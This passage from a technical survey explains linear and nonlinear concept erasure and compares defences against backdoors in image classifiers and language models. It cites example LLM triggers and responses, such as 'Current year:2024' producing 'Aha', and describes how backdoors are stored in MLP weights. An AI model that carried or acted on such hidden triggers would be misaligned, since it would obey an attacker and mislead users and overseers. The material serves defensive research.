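Here *x̄* is the mean of the representations and Σ is their covariance matrix. The vector *w* contains the weights of a linear regression that predicts *Z* from *X*, so LEACE subtracts *s* in proportion to how strongly the representation indicates *Z*.

Belrose and colleagues give an example in which *X*₁ and *Z* are independent, each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and *X*₂ = *X*₁ + *Z*. The representation (*X*₁, *X*₂) takes the values (1, 2), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, −2). Only *X*₂ covaries with *Z*, so *s* = (0, 1). An orthogonal projection sets *X*₂ to zero, a squared change of *X*₂², which averages 2. LEACE recovers *Z* as *X*₂ − *X*₁ and subtracts it from *X*₂, giving (*X*₁, *X*₁), a squared change of *Z*² = 1. Both results depend only on *X*₁, but LEACE's oblique projection keeps the part of *X*₂ that *X*₁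 predicts, so a later layer that uses *X*₂ gets a value closer to the original in mean squared distance.

Real language models show the same advantage. When Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B, the model's error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. SAL, a method that uses orthogonal projections, raised it to 3.24, which is worse than predicting words from their frequencies alone (2.90). Deleting random directions had no measurable effect. Some of the loss under LEACE is expected because a model needs grammar to predict text, but the further loss under SAL was avoidable. However, oblique projections like LEACE's can lengthen vectors. In some models the activations grew until the output failed, so the researchers had to mix in some of the orthogonal projection.

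They also erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. A classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the gap between how often it correctly identified women's and men's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier on the erased representations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. Linear erasure gives men and women the same average scores, but the classifier can still make different decisions for the two groups.

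### Preserving the covariance with the task

LEACE ignores the task, which matters when *Y* and *Z* are correlated. Suppose both are +1 or −1, each value is equally common, and they agree 90% of the time. Their covariance is then 0.8. Suppose also that the layer stores them in separate coordinates, *X* = (*Y*, *Z*). The direction to delete is *s* = (0.8, 1), which points largely along *Y* although *Z* has a coordinate of its own. LEACE returns

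(*Y* − 0.8*Z*, 0).

The first coordinate becomes ±0.2 in the 90% of examples where *Y* and *Z* agree, and ±1.8 in the others. Its sign still gives *Y*, but for most examples a later layer receives only a fifth of the original signal, and a little noise could flip the sign.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose a method called SPLICE that also uses the task labels. The projection *P* must satisfy two constraints,

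*P*·Cov(*X*, *Z*) = 0 and *P*·Cov(*X*, *Y*) = Cov(*X*, *Y*),

and among the projections that satisfy both, SPLICE takes the one that changes the representation least. In the example it returns

((*Y* − 0.8*Z*)/0.36) · (1, 0.8).

SPLICE therefore keeps the same quantity as LEACE but multiplies it, and any noise in it, by 2.8. If *Y* and *Z* agreed 99% of the time, the factor would be 25. If they always agreed, the two covariance vectors would coincide, and *P* would have to both delete and preserve the same direction, so there would be no solution. There is also no solution if *Y* and *Z* differ but the layer stores only their sum. With more than two classes, the covariances span several directions, and a single shared direction rules out a solution.

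Whether SPLICE improves on LEACE depends on how the projected representations are used. Holstege and colleagues prove that refitting a linear classifier without a penalty on its weights gives the same predictions for every projection that deletes the same directions, because the classifier can undo any rescaling by adjusting its weights. The choice of projection matters when the refitting includes a penalty, or when the later layers stay fixed, as they usually do in a language model.

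Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to recognise biographies of professors and then erased gender from its representations. They varied the correlation between being a professor and being male in the training data, and made the two unrelated in the test data. At higher correlations, SPLICE had better average and worst-group accuracy than LEACE and SAL. At 90% agreement between the profession and gender labels, LEACE preserved 7% of the squared covariance between representation and profession, and SAL preserved 0.1%. On the full set of 28 professions, where the link with gender is weaker, SPLICE had no clear advantage over LEACE.

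The second case used Llama models that continued sentences such as "the plumber wanted that". Some professions are linked to men only by stereotype (plumber), and others by the meaning of the word (waiter, as opposed to waitress). The aim was to erase the stereotype and keep the meaning. The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" increase when a profession's stereotype score or factual score rises by one unit.

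| Projection on the last layer | Llama 2 7B, stereotype | Llama 2 7B, fact | Llama 3 8B, stereotype | Llama 3 8B, fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 15.7 | 4.0 | 19.0 |
| SAL | 0.8 | 5.9 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| LEACE | 0.9 | 12.1 | 0.9 | 7.7 |
| SPLICE | 0.8 | 24.3 | 0.8 | 13.4 |

All three methods removed the effect of the stereotype, and SPLICE kept the most factual information. But in Llama 2 7B, SPLICE made the factual effect stronger than in the original model, raising it to 78 when applied to the last nine layers. Evidently, preserving a covariance does not always preserve behaviour. SPLICE also amplified the preserved signal in photographs of faces. When Holstege and colleagues erased smiling while preserving glasses, it darkened the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lightened it for people without. On a task with 40 professions to preserve, SPLICE did worse as they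 applied it to more layers.

### The cost of full independence

In the example with 90% agreement, LEACE and SPLICE preserve *Y* completely, but a nonlinear probe can still recover *Z* from what they leave. The remaining value, *Y* − 0.8*Z*, is 0.2 or −1.8 when *Z* is +1, and −0.2 or 1.8 when *Z* is −1.

A stricter requirement is that the erased representation *R* be statistically independent of *Z*, so that no probe of any kind can read it. This limits what *R* can reveal about the task. Let *I* be mutual information, and let *H*(*Y* | *Z*) be the uncertainty about *Y* that remains once *Z* is known. Then

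*I*(*R*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*R*; *Y*, *Z*) = *I*(*R*; *Z*) + *I*(*R*; *Y* | *Z*) = *I*(*R*; *Y* | *Z*) ≤ *H*(*Y* | *Z*).

The first step holds because adding *Z* to *Y* can't reduce the information that *R* has about them. The second splits that information into two parts, and the first part is zero by independence. For two balanced binary variables that agree with probability *p*,

*H*(*Y* | *Z*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

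Making *R* independent of *Z* also limits accuracy. Suppose a classifier reads *R* and predicts +1 for a share *q* of the examples. Because of the independence, this share is the same for both values of *Z*. If the label agrees with *Z* 90% of the time, the share of examples labeled +1 is 0.9 when *Z* is +1 and 0.1 when *Z* is −1. The classifier therefore errs on at least |0.9 − *q*| of the first group and |*q* − 0.1| of the second. These add up to at least 0.8, so the average error across the two groups is at least 40%.

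| Agreement between *Y* and *Z* | Upper bound on information about *Y* (of 1 bit) | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 60% |
| 95% | 0.29 bits | 55% |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 51% |

For data with the stated correlation, no erasure method can exceed these limits, however good the representation. If *Y* and *Z* are unrelated, *H*(*Y* | *Z*) is the full bit, and erasing *Z* need not remove any information about *Y*.

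The unavoidable loss is smaller for backdoors because triggers are usually rare. In the earlier clean-label example, a fifth of the positive examples and none of the negative ones contain the trigger. Knowing whether the trigger is present leaves 0.89 bits of uncertainty about the class, and a classifier using a representation independent of the trigger can still reach about 94% accuracy. The loss is mainly a problem for natural spurious features, which occur in most of the data.

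### Independence within each class

Requiring a representation *R* to be fully independent of the background *Z* can also be wrong. The representation *R* = *Y* is perfect for the task and contains nothing about the background except what the label *Y* implies, but the requirement rules it out whenever *Y* and *Z* are dependent. If the label and background agree in 90% of examples, a probe could predict the background from *R* with 90% accuracy, even though the network has discarded the background itself.

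A more suitable requirement for spurious features is that the representation *R* be independent of the spurious feature *Z* given the class *Y*. Among waterbirds, *R* should then have the same distribution on water backgrounds as on land backgrounds, and likewise among landbirds. The representation *R* = *Y* satisfies this requirement, so meeting it need not remove any task information. A matching test would try to detect the background from *R* separately within each class.

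Another option is to fit the eraser on balanced data. Giving the four combinations of *Y* and *Z* equal weight makes the covariance between them zero. For *X* = (*Y*, *Z*), the direction to delete becomes (0, 1), and LEACE returns (*Y*, 0) instead of (*Y* − 0.8*Z*, 0). Balancing is slightly weaker than requiring independence within each class. On balanced data, the product *YZ* is independent of *Z*, but *YZ* and *Y* together determine *Z*.

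Both options need examples in which the two signals do not match. Without them, the background does not vary within a class, so every representation satisfies the requirement, even one that encodes only the background. Clean-label poisoning is easier in this respect because the target class contains examples with and without the trigger. In the earlier example, comparing the averages of all triggered and all untriggered examples gave a direction that mostly reflected class. Within the positive class, the averages are (1, 1) and (1, 0), so their difference is exactly the trigger direction. But to compute these averages, the defender would need to know which examples contain the trigger.

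Full independence is appropriate when the purpose is to hide *Z*, such as a person's gender, because even the correct profession is a clue to it. The right condition can also depend on how the correlation arose. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) cites work by Veitch and colleagues that uses a causal model of the data to choose which independence condition to enforce when training a classifier.

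### Nonlinear erasure

Most research on nonlinear erasure aims for full independence and does not assume a particular task. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves that, in this setting, a representation *R* that is independent of *Z* can retain at most *H*(*X* | *Z*) bits about the original representation *X*. For every bit *R* retains beyond that limit, it contains at least one bit about *Z*.

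The paper also constructs erasers that reach the bound when the representation takes finitely many values, no value is shared between groups, and the groups have the same probabilities up to relabelling. The eraser maps each group's values one-to-one onto a common set, matching values of equal probability. In tests on synthetic data with equal distributions, this eraser reached the bound. LEACE kept much of the information but leaked the concept, while earlier nonlinear methods erased the concept but lost most of the other information. When the distributions differed, the new eraser still removed the concept completely but fell short of the bound.

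An eraser can reach this bound and still remove the information needed for the task. In the example *X* = (*Y*, *Z*) with 90% agreement, the values (1, 1) and (−1, −1) each make up 90% of their group, so the eraser maps them to the same point. Its output is equivalent to *YZ*, which shows only whether the two signals agree. This output retains all 0.47 bits that the bound allows, but it is independent of both *Y* and *Z*, so it is useless for predicting the label.

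Practical methods must estimate dependence from samples. Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, LEOPARD, learns an orthogonal projection that makes the groups' distributions match as closely as possible. The number of dimensions it keeps sets the balance between erasure and task accuracy. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, minimise HSIC, the dependence measure that Darbinyan and colleagues used to split bird from background. HSIC measures correlation between smooth functions *f*(*R*) and *g*(*Z*). With suitable function classes, it is zero only if *R* and *Z* are independent.

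Obliviator alternates between two steps. The first trains an encoder to make its output less dependent on *Z* while keeping its dependence on the original representation and, if available, the task labels. The second recombines the encoder's features to make task information more prominent, using only combinations that do not covary with *Z*. Because erasure is gradual, Akbari and colleagues can trace how task accuracy falls along the way. On three datasets, Obliviator reduced the accuracy of nonlinear probes to chance, while the best earlier methods left it 8 to 14 percentage points above chance.

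Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use a simpler objective. An encoder *e* produces *R* = *e*(*X*), and a decoder *d* reconstructs the original representation from *R* and *Z* together. Training minimises

E‖*X* − *d*(*R*, *Z*)‖² + λ·HSIC(*R*, *Z*).

Because the decoder receives *Z* separately, *R* does not need to contain it. Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and *R* is independent of *Z*, then *R* retains as much information about *X* as any representation independent of *Z* can. The proof assumes that *X* consists of *Z* and content independent of *Z*. They point out that if the content to be kept is correlated with *Z*, as a task label may be, it cannot be fully preserved while *Z* is fully erased. The product *YZ* also meets the theorem's conditions, so the theorem does not guarantee that *R* preserves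 the task label.

The table compares how well these methods erase gender from BERT's representations of biographies. The figures come from two studies with somewhat different tests, so small differences between the figures mean little.

| Method | Accuracy of gender probe | Accuracy on profession | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
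| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% | Simai and colleagues |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% | Simai and colleagues |
| Conditional autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% | Simai and colleagues |

The autoencoder hid gender from nonlinear probes while losing only about 6 points of accuracy on profession, without using profession labels. LEOPARD and Obliviator lost 15 to 25 points. Much of that loss therefore came from the methods and was not necessary for hiding gender. The autoencoder also outperformed Obliviator on representations from GPT-2, DeepSeek and LLaMA.

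The damage from erasing a correlated signal also depends on the model. Akbari and colleagues found that erasing gender from LLaMA's representations did less damage than erasing it from BERT's. In DeepSeek, fully erasing gender only mildly reduced accuracy at predicting profession. They suggest that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, not necessarily a real-world link between gender and the task. This explanation can apply only to losses beyond the information bound, because that bound depends on the data, not the model.

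Akbari and colleagues also erased race from representations of tweets while varying its correlation with sentiment. Erasure reduced sentiment accuracy more when the correlation was stronger. They attribute this to the skewed sample, which biases the estimate of the true dependence. The bound suggests a second reason, because making the representation independent of race within the sample leaves at most 0.72 bits of information about the label when 80% of happy tweets come from one group and 80% of sad tweets come from the other.

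Even if the probes tested predict *Z* no better than chance, the representation may still depend on *Z*, since a different probe might succeed. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can prevent every nonlinear probe from recovering *Z* without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could contain *Z* in encrypted form, and removing it would probably be at least as hard as decrypting it.

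Another difficulty is that the original model's later layers can't use an encoder's output, because it is in a new format. The autoencoder's decoder can rebuild the representation in the original format with a different value of *Z*. Simai and colleagues tried this on the language model Qwen2.5-7B, with toxicity as *Z*. Replacing whole hidden states could let reconstruction errors accumulate as the model generates text, so they added only the difference between the "non-toxic" and "toxic" reconstructions to the original states. This lowered the average toxicity score from 0.163 to 0.074, while perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under the unmodified model, rose from 3.44 to 3.81. Tripling the added difference lowered toxicity to 0.018 but raised perplexity to twice its original value.

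## Defences that split the hidden state into two parts

Some defences find the unwanted signal in a hidden representation, separate it from the task features and neutralise it in a single procedure, so they rely on all five premises of the argument for separation at once. In the simplest version, the defender learns a mask *m*, which has a number between 0 and 1 for each coordinate of the hidden state *h*, and writes

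*h* = *m* ⊙ *h* + (1 − *m*) ⊙ *h*,

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate. The first part should contain the task features and the second the suspect ones. A mask can only sort whole coordinates, so it can't separate signals that share the same neurons. Some of the later methods therefore split the representation along directions or look for suspect weights, and one leaves the trigger's signal in place and changes the model's response to it.

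### Training a backdoored model on purpose

Deconfounded representation learning, a 2023 defence for image classifiers, trains two models on the same poisoned data. According to *Information Blackhole* (2026), the defence treats the trigger as a confounding factor, which the model should separate from the meaning of the image. A confounder is a common cause that makes two things vary together although neither causes the other. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker's decision to poison an image determines both the trigger and the label, which creates a link between them that is unrelated to the object shown.

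The first model is deliberately backdoored, so that its representation *R*_b captures the trigger. The second learns the task, while a penalty pushes its representation *R* to be independent of *R*_b. In outline, the second model minimises

E[ℓ(*R*, *y*)] + λ·*D*(*R*, *R*_b),

where ℓ is the loss for predicting the label *y* from *R*, *D* measures dependence, for instance as mutual information, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

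Suppose the first model has learned only whether the trigger is present. If the attacker took images from every class and relabelled them, the trigger is unrelated to what the images show. The second model can then represent the objects without penalty, but it can't represent the trigger, so it can't fit the attacker's labels. In clean-label poisoning, the penalty also removes some information about the class, but not much if triggers are rare.

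A bigger problem is that if the first model also learns the task, requiring independence from *R*_b removes much of the task information too. The first model must therefore learn the trigger and little else. Stopping its training early can achieve this if the network learns the trigger before the task. The defence thus depends mostly on premise 3, that the unwanted signal leaves a trace. Like other early-learning defences, it is weak against triggers that are no easier to learn than the task.

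### Finding the benign features first

Trigger inversion reconstructs a trigger from a backdoored model without any triggered examples. Most earlier methods search for the backdoor directly, and they must search each class separately because any class could be the target. They also assume a particular way of combining trigger and image, such as pasting a patch over some of the pixels. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) show in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* that relying on this assumption can fail. Under an attack whose trigger differs from image to image, two leading methods produced images whose hidden representations were far from those of the actual poisoned images.

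Xu and colleagues start from the other side, because a defender usually has some clean images but no triggered ones. They first look for the features that the model needs to classify clean images, and treat the rest as suspect. Let *S*_a be the network's convolutional layers, which compute the features, and *S*_b its final layers, which turn them into a prediction. The mask *m* minimises

Σ [ℓ(*S*_b(*m* ⊙ *S*_a(*x*)), *y*) − ℓ(*S*_b((1 − *m*) ⊙ *S*_a(*x*)), *y*)]

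over the clean images *x* with labels *y*. The first term rewards correct predictions from the benign part, and the second rewards wrong predictions from the remainder.

The second term matters when several neurons carry the same information, because it makes the mask put all the task features in the benign part instead of just enough to classify correctly. Suppose two neurons both store the class as +1 or −1, and the final layer adds them. If the mask puts only one of them in the benign part, that part and the remainder both classify every image correctly. Their losses cancel, so the objective is 0. If the mask puts both neurons in the benign part, the logistic loss is 0.13 for that part and 0.69 for the empty remainder, so the objective falls to −0.57.

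But a third neuron that responds only to the trigger is inactive on clean images, so its mask value has no effect on the objective. The method can assign such a neuron to one of the two parts only if the neuron is at least slightly active on clean images. The objective would then tend to move the neuron into the remainder, because a constant push towards the target class is wrong for most images.

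Once the mask is fixed, Xu and colleagues train a generator *G* that turns a clean image into a triggered one. It minimises

Σ [‖*m* ⊙ (*S*_a(*x*) − *S*_a(*G*(*x*)))‖ − ‖(1 − *m*) ⊙ (*S*_a(*x*) − *S*_a(*G*(*x*)))‖],

subject to ‖*x* − *G*(*x*)‖ ≤ τ. The generator looks for a small change to the image that leaves the benign features almost as they were and changes the others as much as possible. The reconstructed trigger is the difference *G*(*x*) − *x*. A single generator is enough because the objective doesn't mention a target class.

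The objective also has no term for misclassification, so a change that activates harmless features outside the benign part can score as well as the real trigger. The limit τ brings back the assumption that triggers are small, so it might exclude the computer-generated hats that Khaddaj and colleagues pasted onto cats.

Xu and colleagues build two defences on the generator. One fine-tunes the classifier *f* to minimise

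ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) + ℓ(*f*(*G*(*x*)), *y*) + ‖*S*_a(*x*) − *S*_a(*G*(*x*))‖,

so that it gives the correct label with or without the reconstructed trigger and represents both versions alike. The defender can alternate between this step and refitting the generator, in case part of the backdoor remains. The other defence leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second generator to undo the first, which then cleans every image before classification. Xu and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on benchmark image datasets, and resistance to attacks adapted to their method.

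The defender needs full access to the model and a few correctly labelled clean images, but not the training data. The method depends most on premise 4, that the task does not need the components that carry the unwanted signal. If a trigger consists of ordinary image content, classifying clean images requires the same features, so the mask puts them in the benign part and the generator avoids changing them. The method would also miss most natural spurious features. In Waterbirds, for example, the background helps to classify ordinary images, so the mask would put it in the benign part unless the defender's images were balanced.

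### Masks and contrasts in language models

*RepGuard* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures, local consistency and sample-wise deviation, to identify suspicious patterns in a language model's hidden representations. An adaptive mask then splits the representations into independent spaces, isolating the features that the backdoor uses as shortcuts while preserving those relevant to the task. Training combines several objectives and does not depend on a specific trigger pattern.

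Niu and colleagues tested *RepGuard* against four types of attack, using backdoors that make a model either refuse requests or comply with harmful ones. *RepGuard* reduced attack success by nearly 80% on average and kept performance on clean data close to the original. After a reduction of that size, an attack that had always succeeded would still work on about one in five triggered prompts.

*RepGuard* depends mainly on premise 3, because its two measures have to identify the backdoor. Deviation alone shows only that an example is unusual, and a legitimate but rare request may be unusual too. The measures' effectiveness also appears to depend on the labels, since Zeng and colleagues found *RepGuard* far more effective against clean-label than dirty-label backdoors.

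*Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation* (Zhong, Xu and Naseem, 2026) describes a method that changes the model's activations while it generates text, without an auxiliary model or additional dataset. The method compares relatively more benign settings with relatively more poisoned ones, and splits the activations into steering vectors. It is based on the idea that two prompts can contain the same benign meaning in different proportions even if both are similarly backdoored.

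A simple calculation shows why such a comparison could help. Suppose the benign meaning has direction *u*, the backdoor has direction *v*, and two prompts have the hidden states

*h*₁ = 0.9*u* + *v*, *h*₂ = 0.5*u* + *v*.

Both hidden states contain the full backdoor, so it cancels out of their difference, which is 0.4*u*. Adding a multiple of this difference during generation would strengthen the benign meaning relative to the backdoor. If the first prompt's hidden state instead contained 1.2*v*, the difference would be 0.4*u* + 0.2*v*, and adding it would strengthen the backdoor too. The two hidden states cannot be used to tell which case applies, since many combinations of directions and weights produce the same two vectors. Premise 1 is therefore the most important, because something about the two settings must indicate which part of the difference is benign.

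Zhong and colleagues report that their method was effective against several state-of-the-art attacks and could even outperform steering based on a separate dataset.

### Comparing variants of the suspect model

A defender could find a backdoor's effect on the weights by comparing the suspect model with a clean version, but often no clean version is available. In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) instead plant new backdoors in copies of the suspect model and look for the weights that change most.

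They first examined where fine-tuning stores a backdoor. They poisoned LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 blocks, each with an attention part and an MLP, and then undid some of the weight changes that the poisoning had caused:

- Undoing all the changes to attention left the backdoor working, while undoing all the changes to the MLPs eliminated it.
- Undoing the MLP changes in consecutive blocks eliminated the backdoor only if it covered at least 12 blocks. When they also undid the attention changes, four to six blocks were enough.
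- Shuffling the MLP changes among the blocks left the backdoor working.

Li and Kim conclude that the MLPs store the link between trigger and response many times over, and that activation in any single block can reach the output. The second experiment supports a weaker claim, because undoing the changes in 12 blocks disabled the backdoor even though the other 20 blocks kept theirs.

These experiments also do not rule out that attention matters to a backdoor. Attention heads gather the tokens of the French trigger that Kulumba and colleagues traced, and Li and Kim think that attention amplifies the trigger's signal. Heads that can already pick out unusual words may not need to change when a model learns a backdoor.

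Because the changes are spread over many blocks, Li and Kim search for suspect channels, the hidden units of the MLPs, in every layer:

1. Make several pairs of copies of the suspect model. Fine-tune one copy in each pair on clean examples, and the other on the same clean examples plus versions with an invented trigger and response. Use different examples, triggers and responses for each pair.
2. For pair *i*, subtract the weights of the clean-trained copy from those of the poisoned one, Δᵢ = θᵢ(poisoned) − θᵢ(clean).
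3. Score every channel *j* by how much its weights differ and how consistent the differences are across pairs.
4. Reset the highest-scoring channels of each layer in the suspect model.
5. Fine-tune the result on about 200 clean examples for five passes.

With *N* pairs, the score is

*s*ⱼ = (1/*N*) Σᵢ ‖Δᵢⱼ‖ + λ · (2/(*N*(*N* − 1))) Σ_{i<k} max(0, cos(Δᵢⱼ, Δₖⱼ)),

where Δᵢⱼ is the part of Δᵢ that belongs to channel *j*, and λ = 0.01. The first term is the average size of the difference. The second measures how closely the differences point in the same direction, ignoring pairs in which they point in opposite directions.

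The subtraction in step 2 removes the need for a clean reference model. Both copies start from the suspect model and train on the same clean examples, so the original backdoor and the general effects of fine-tuning largely cancel. But the differences then contain little direct evidence of the original backdoor, so Li and Kim have to assume that it uses the same channels as the new ones. The defence depends mostly on this assumption, which is a form of premise 3 and could fail for backdoors made in another way. For example, the features that Mahmoud and colleagues found in several fine-tuned backdoors transferred least well to one made by editing weights.

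Li and Kim tested two situations. With full access, they could change all the weights, and they reset 3% of the MLP channels in a model with 7 billion parameters (7B) and 8% in one with 13 billion (13B). In the other, the backdoor was in a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to a model whose original weights stay unchanged. They could change only the adapter, and they zeroed 35% of its MLP updates for the 7B model and 40% for the 13B model. The table shows attack success averaged over five attacks. The trigger changes the tone of the answer in the sentiment task and makes the model refuse in the refusal task.

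| Task and model | No defence | Best other method, full access | Li and Kim, full access | Li and Kim, adapter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 7B | 28.2% | 8.7% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Sentiment, 13B | 52.4% | 17.9% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| Refusal, 7B | 82.0% | 43.6% | 6.7% | 10.8% |
| Refusal, 13B | 87.7% | 61.8% | 26.5% | 12.9% |

The sentiment averages are low even without a defence because two of the five attacks succeeded less than 7% of the time. For the last row, the paper reports an average of 84.8% without a defence, but the five individual figures average 87.7%.

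The choice of channels matters. One comparison method in the adapter setting removed random components and then fine-tuned the model in the same way. With this method, attacks in the refusal task succeeded 65% of the time on the smaller model and 83% on the larger, compared with 11% and 13% with Li and Kim's selection.

The evidence that different backdoors share a consistent signature is weaker. Li and Kim tested each term of the score separately on one refusal backdoor in the 7B model. Selecting channels by the size of the differences alone reduced attack success from 100% to 10.3%, about the same as the full score (10.7%), while selecting them by consistency alone left it at 77%. The consistency term slightly improved accuracy on ordinary tasks, from 58.9% to 59.4%, but did not help remove the backdoor. Removal seems to depend on finding the channels that poisoning changes most, whether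 or not they change in the same direction each time.

Using more pairs still reduced attack success on the same backdoor, from 40.9% with one pair to 10.7% with six, but further pairs brought little improvement. Six pairs require 12 fine-tuning runs before the repair begins. The defence may also work better because invented backdoors can resemble real ones. In the paper's illustration, the attacker's trigger "BadMagic" produces "You are stupid!", and an invented trigger, "PurpleWolf", produces "You are garbage!". The tested attacks also include longer triggers built into the prompt, so the results do not depend entirely on this resemblance.

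The repaired models performed better on ordinary tasks than the attacked ones, though not always as well as clean models. For one sentiment attack on the 7B model, the dialogue quality score fell from 6.27 to 3.52 after the attack and rose to 5.68 after a repair with full access. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 23.0% to 13.6% and rose to 17.6% after the repair. Fine-tuning on clean examples thus offsets some of the damage from resetting channels, so the method doesn't need premise 5 to hold exactly. In another model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Li and Kim also let the method suppress attention heads, which suggests that the MLPs may not be the right place to look in every model.

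### Planting known backdoors

*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also plants new backdoors in a suspect model, but uses them to change how the model responds to the unknown trigger. The method, Locphylax, does not need to find the components that carry the original backdoor.

In Lin and colleagues' main example, an attacker had trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to begin its answers with "Aha" whenever a prompt contained "Current year:2024". As defenders, Lin and colleagues then trained the model to answer "What can I say" to two triggers of their own, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi". In t-SNE maps of the final layer's hidden states at the last prompt token, prompts with the attacker's trigger now lay close to prompts with the new triggers. The pattern in layer 17 was more complicated.

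The proposed explanation is that the new response overwrites the old one. The attacker's trigger also begins to produce "What can I say", although the defender's training never paired the two. The final layer's state at the last token of the prompt determines the first token of the answer, so prompts that lead to the same answer should have similar states there. The cluster therefore results largely from the overwriting, and is weak evidence that the triggers share a mechanism in earlier layers.

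Overwriting was incomplete, so Lin and colleagues added a loss that draws the defender's two triggers together. Let *h* be the final layer's state for a triggered prompt, and μ₁ and μ₂ the average states for the two triggers. The loss is

E₁‖*h* − μ₁‖² + E₂‖*h* − μ₂‖² + E₁‖*h* − μ₂‖² + E₂‖*h* − μ₁‖²,

where E₁ and E₂ average over prompts with the first and second trigger. If *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the first two terms, the third equals *V*₁ + ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² and the fourth *V*₂ + ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖². The whole loss is therefore

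2(*V*₁ + *V*₂ + ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²).

Training reduces the spread within each group and the distance between the groups. This is meant to create a larger, more dominant region for triggered prompts that also captures the unknown trigger. The loss has no term for the unknown trigger, which the defender does not have.

The first stage of training minimises α times this clustering loss plus the ordinary prediction loss on clean prompts and on prompts with the two planted triggers. The factor α brings the two losses to the same order of magnitude. For example, if the prediction loss starts at 2.5 and the clustering loss at 340, α is 0.01, which scales the clustering loss to 3.4.

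In the second stage, the model learns to answer correctly again:

E_clean[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)] + E_trigger[ℓ(*f*(*x*′), *y*)],

where *x*′ is a prompt with a trigger and *y* is the answer that the prompt should receive without it. The defender can only put the planted triggers into these prompts. But if the unknown trigger now leads to almost the same final state, correcting the response to the planted triggers should correct the response to the unknown one too.

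Lin and colleagues tested the method on film-review sentiment, using a word, a sentence or a paragraph as the trigger. The table shows average attack success across the three trigger types.

| Defence | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 41.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| Distillation | 60.1% | 55.3% | 89.3% |
| PDB, which adds a defensive backdoor during training | 39.9% | 18.1% | 39.0% |
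| Fine-mixing, which mixes in the weights of a clean model | 18.7% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Locphylax | 5.9% | 2.9% | 4.4% |

Locphylax had the lowest average attack success rate on every model, and clean accuracy was slightly higher than before the defence. Fine-tuning on clean data hardly weakened the backdoors in the Llama and Qwen models, so further training alone does not explain the result. Locphylax was not best in every case. For example, fine-mixing reduced attack success to 4.2% against the paragraph trigger in Mistral-7B, while Locphylax reduced it to 7.8%. Lin and colleagues also report that the method worked on backdoors planted through reinforcement learning from human feedback and by editing weights. The overall attack success rate they give for Locphylax, 4.41%, is the average of its three figures in the table.

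The defender needs the suspect model and some clean training data, but no clean reference model. The method depends less on premises 4 and 5 than the others do, because it does not delete anything. The model can still recognise the attacker's trigger, as long as it no longer gives the attacker's response. The method relies mainly on a version of premise 3, that the unknown trigger is similar enough to the planted ones for the model to respond to it in the same way. If the model does not, the second stage has no obvious way to change its response to the unknown trigger. A defender can't check this premise directly without the unknown trigger.

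### Premises and requirements compared

The table gives the form that each premise takes in the six methods. Italics mark the premise that carries the most weight.

| Method | 1. What marks the signal | 2. Source of task features | 3. Trace | 4. Separate components | 5. Protecting the task | Data and models needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconfounded representation learning | A deliberately backdoored model learns it | The second model learns them | *The first model learns the trigger and little of the task* | The second model can represent the task without the trigger | Independence costs little if the first model has not learned the task | Poisoned training data, used to train two models |
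| Trigger inversion (Xu and colleagues) | Clean images do not need it | Suspect model | Slight activity on clean images | *Trigger and task use different neurons* | Fine-tuning with correct labels, or cleaning the input | Suspect model and a few labelled clean images |
| *RepGuard* | It is abnormal | The model's hidden representations | *Local consistency and sample-wise deviation* | Independent spaces | Several training objectives | No knowledge of the specific trigger |
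| Contrastive steering (Zhong and colleagues) | *Contrast between more benign and more poisoned settings* | Benign meaning within backdoored prompts | Different proportions of benign meaning | Separate steering vectors | Steering towards benign output | No auxiliary model or additional dataset |
| Comparing variants (Li and Kim) | Planted backdoors change the same weights | Suspect model, with fine-tuning to restore them | *Old and new backdoors use the same channels* | A limited share of the channels | Fine-tuning on about 200 clean examples | Suspect model or adapter, and clean examples for 12 training runs and the repair |
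| Locphylax (Lin and colleagues) | It resembles planted triggers | Suspect model | *The unknown trigger adopts the planted response* | Less important, because nothing is deleted | Training on correct answers | Suspect model, clean training data and two invented triggers |

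## How these defences fare on different kinds of backdoor

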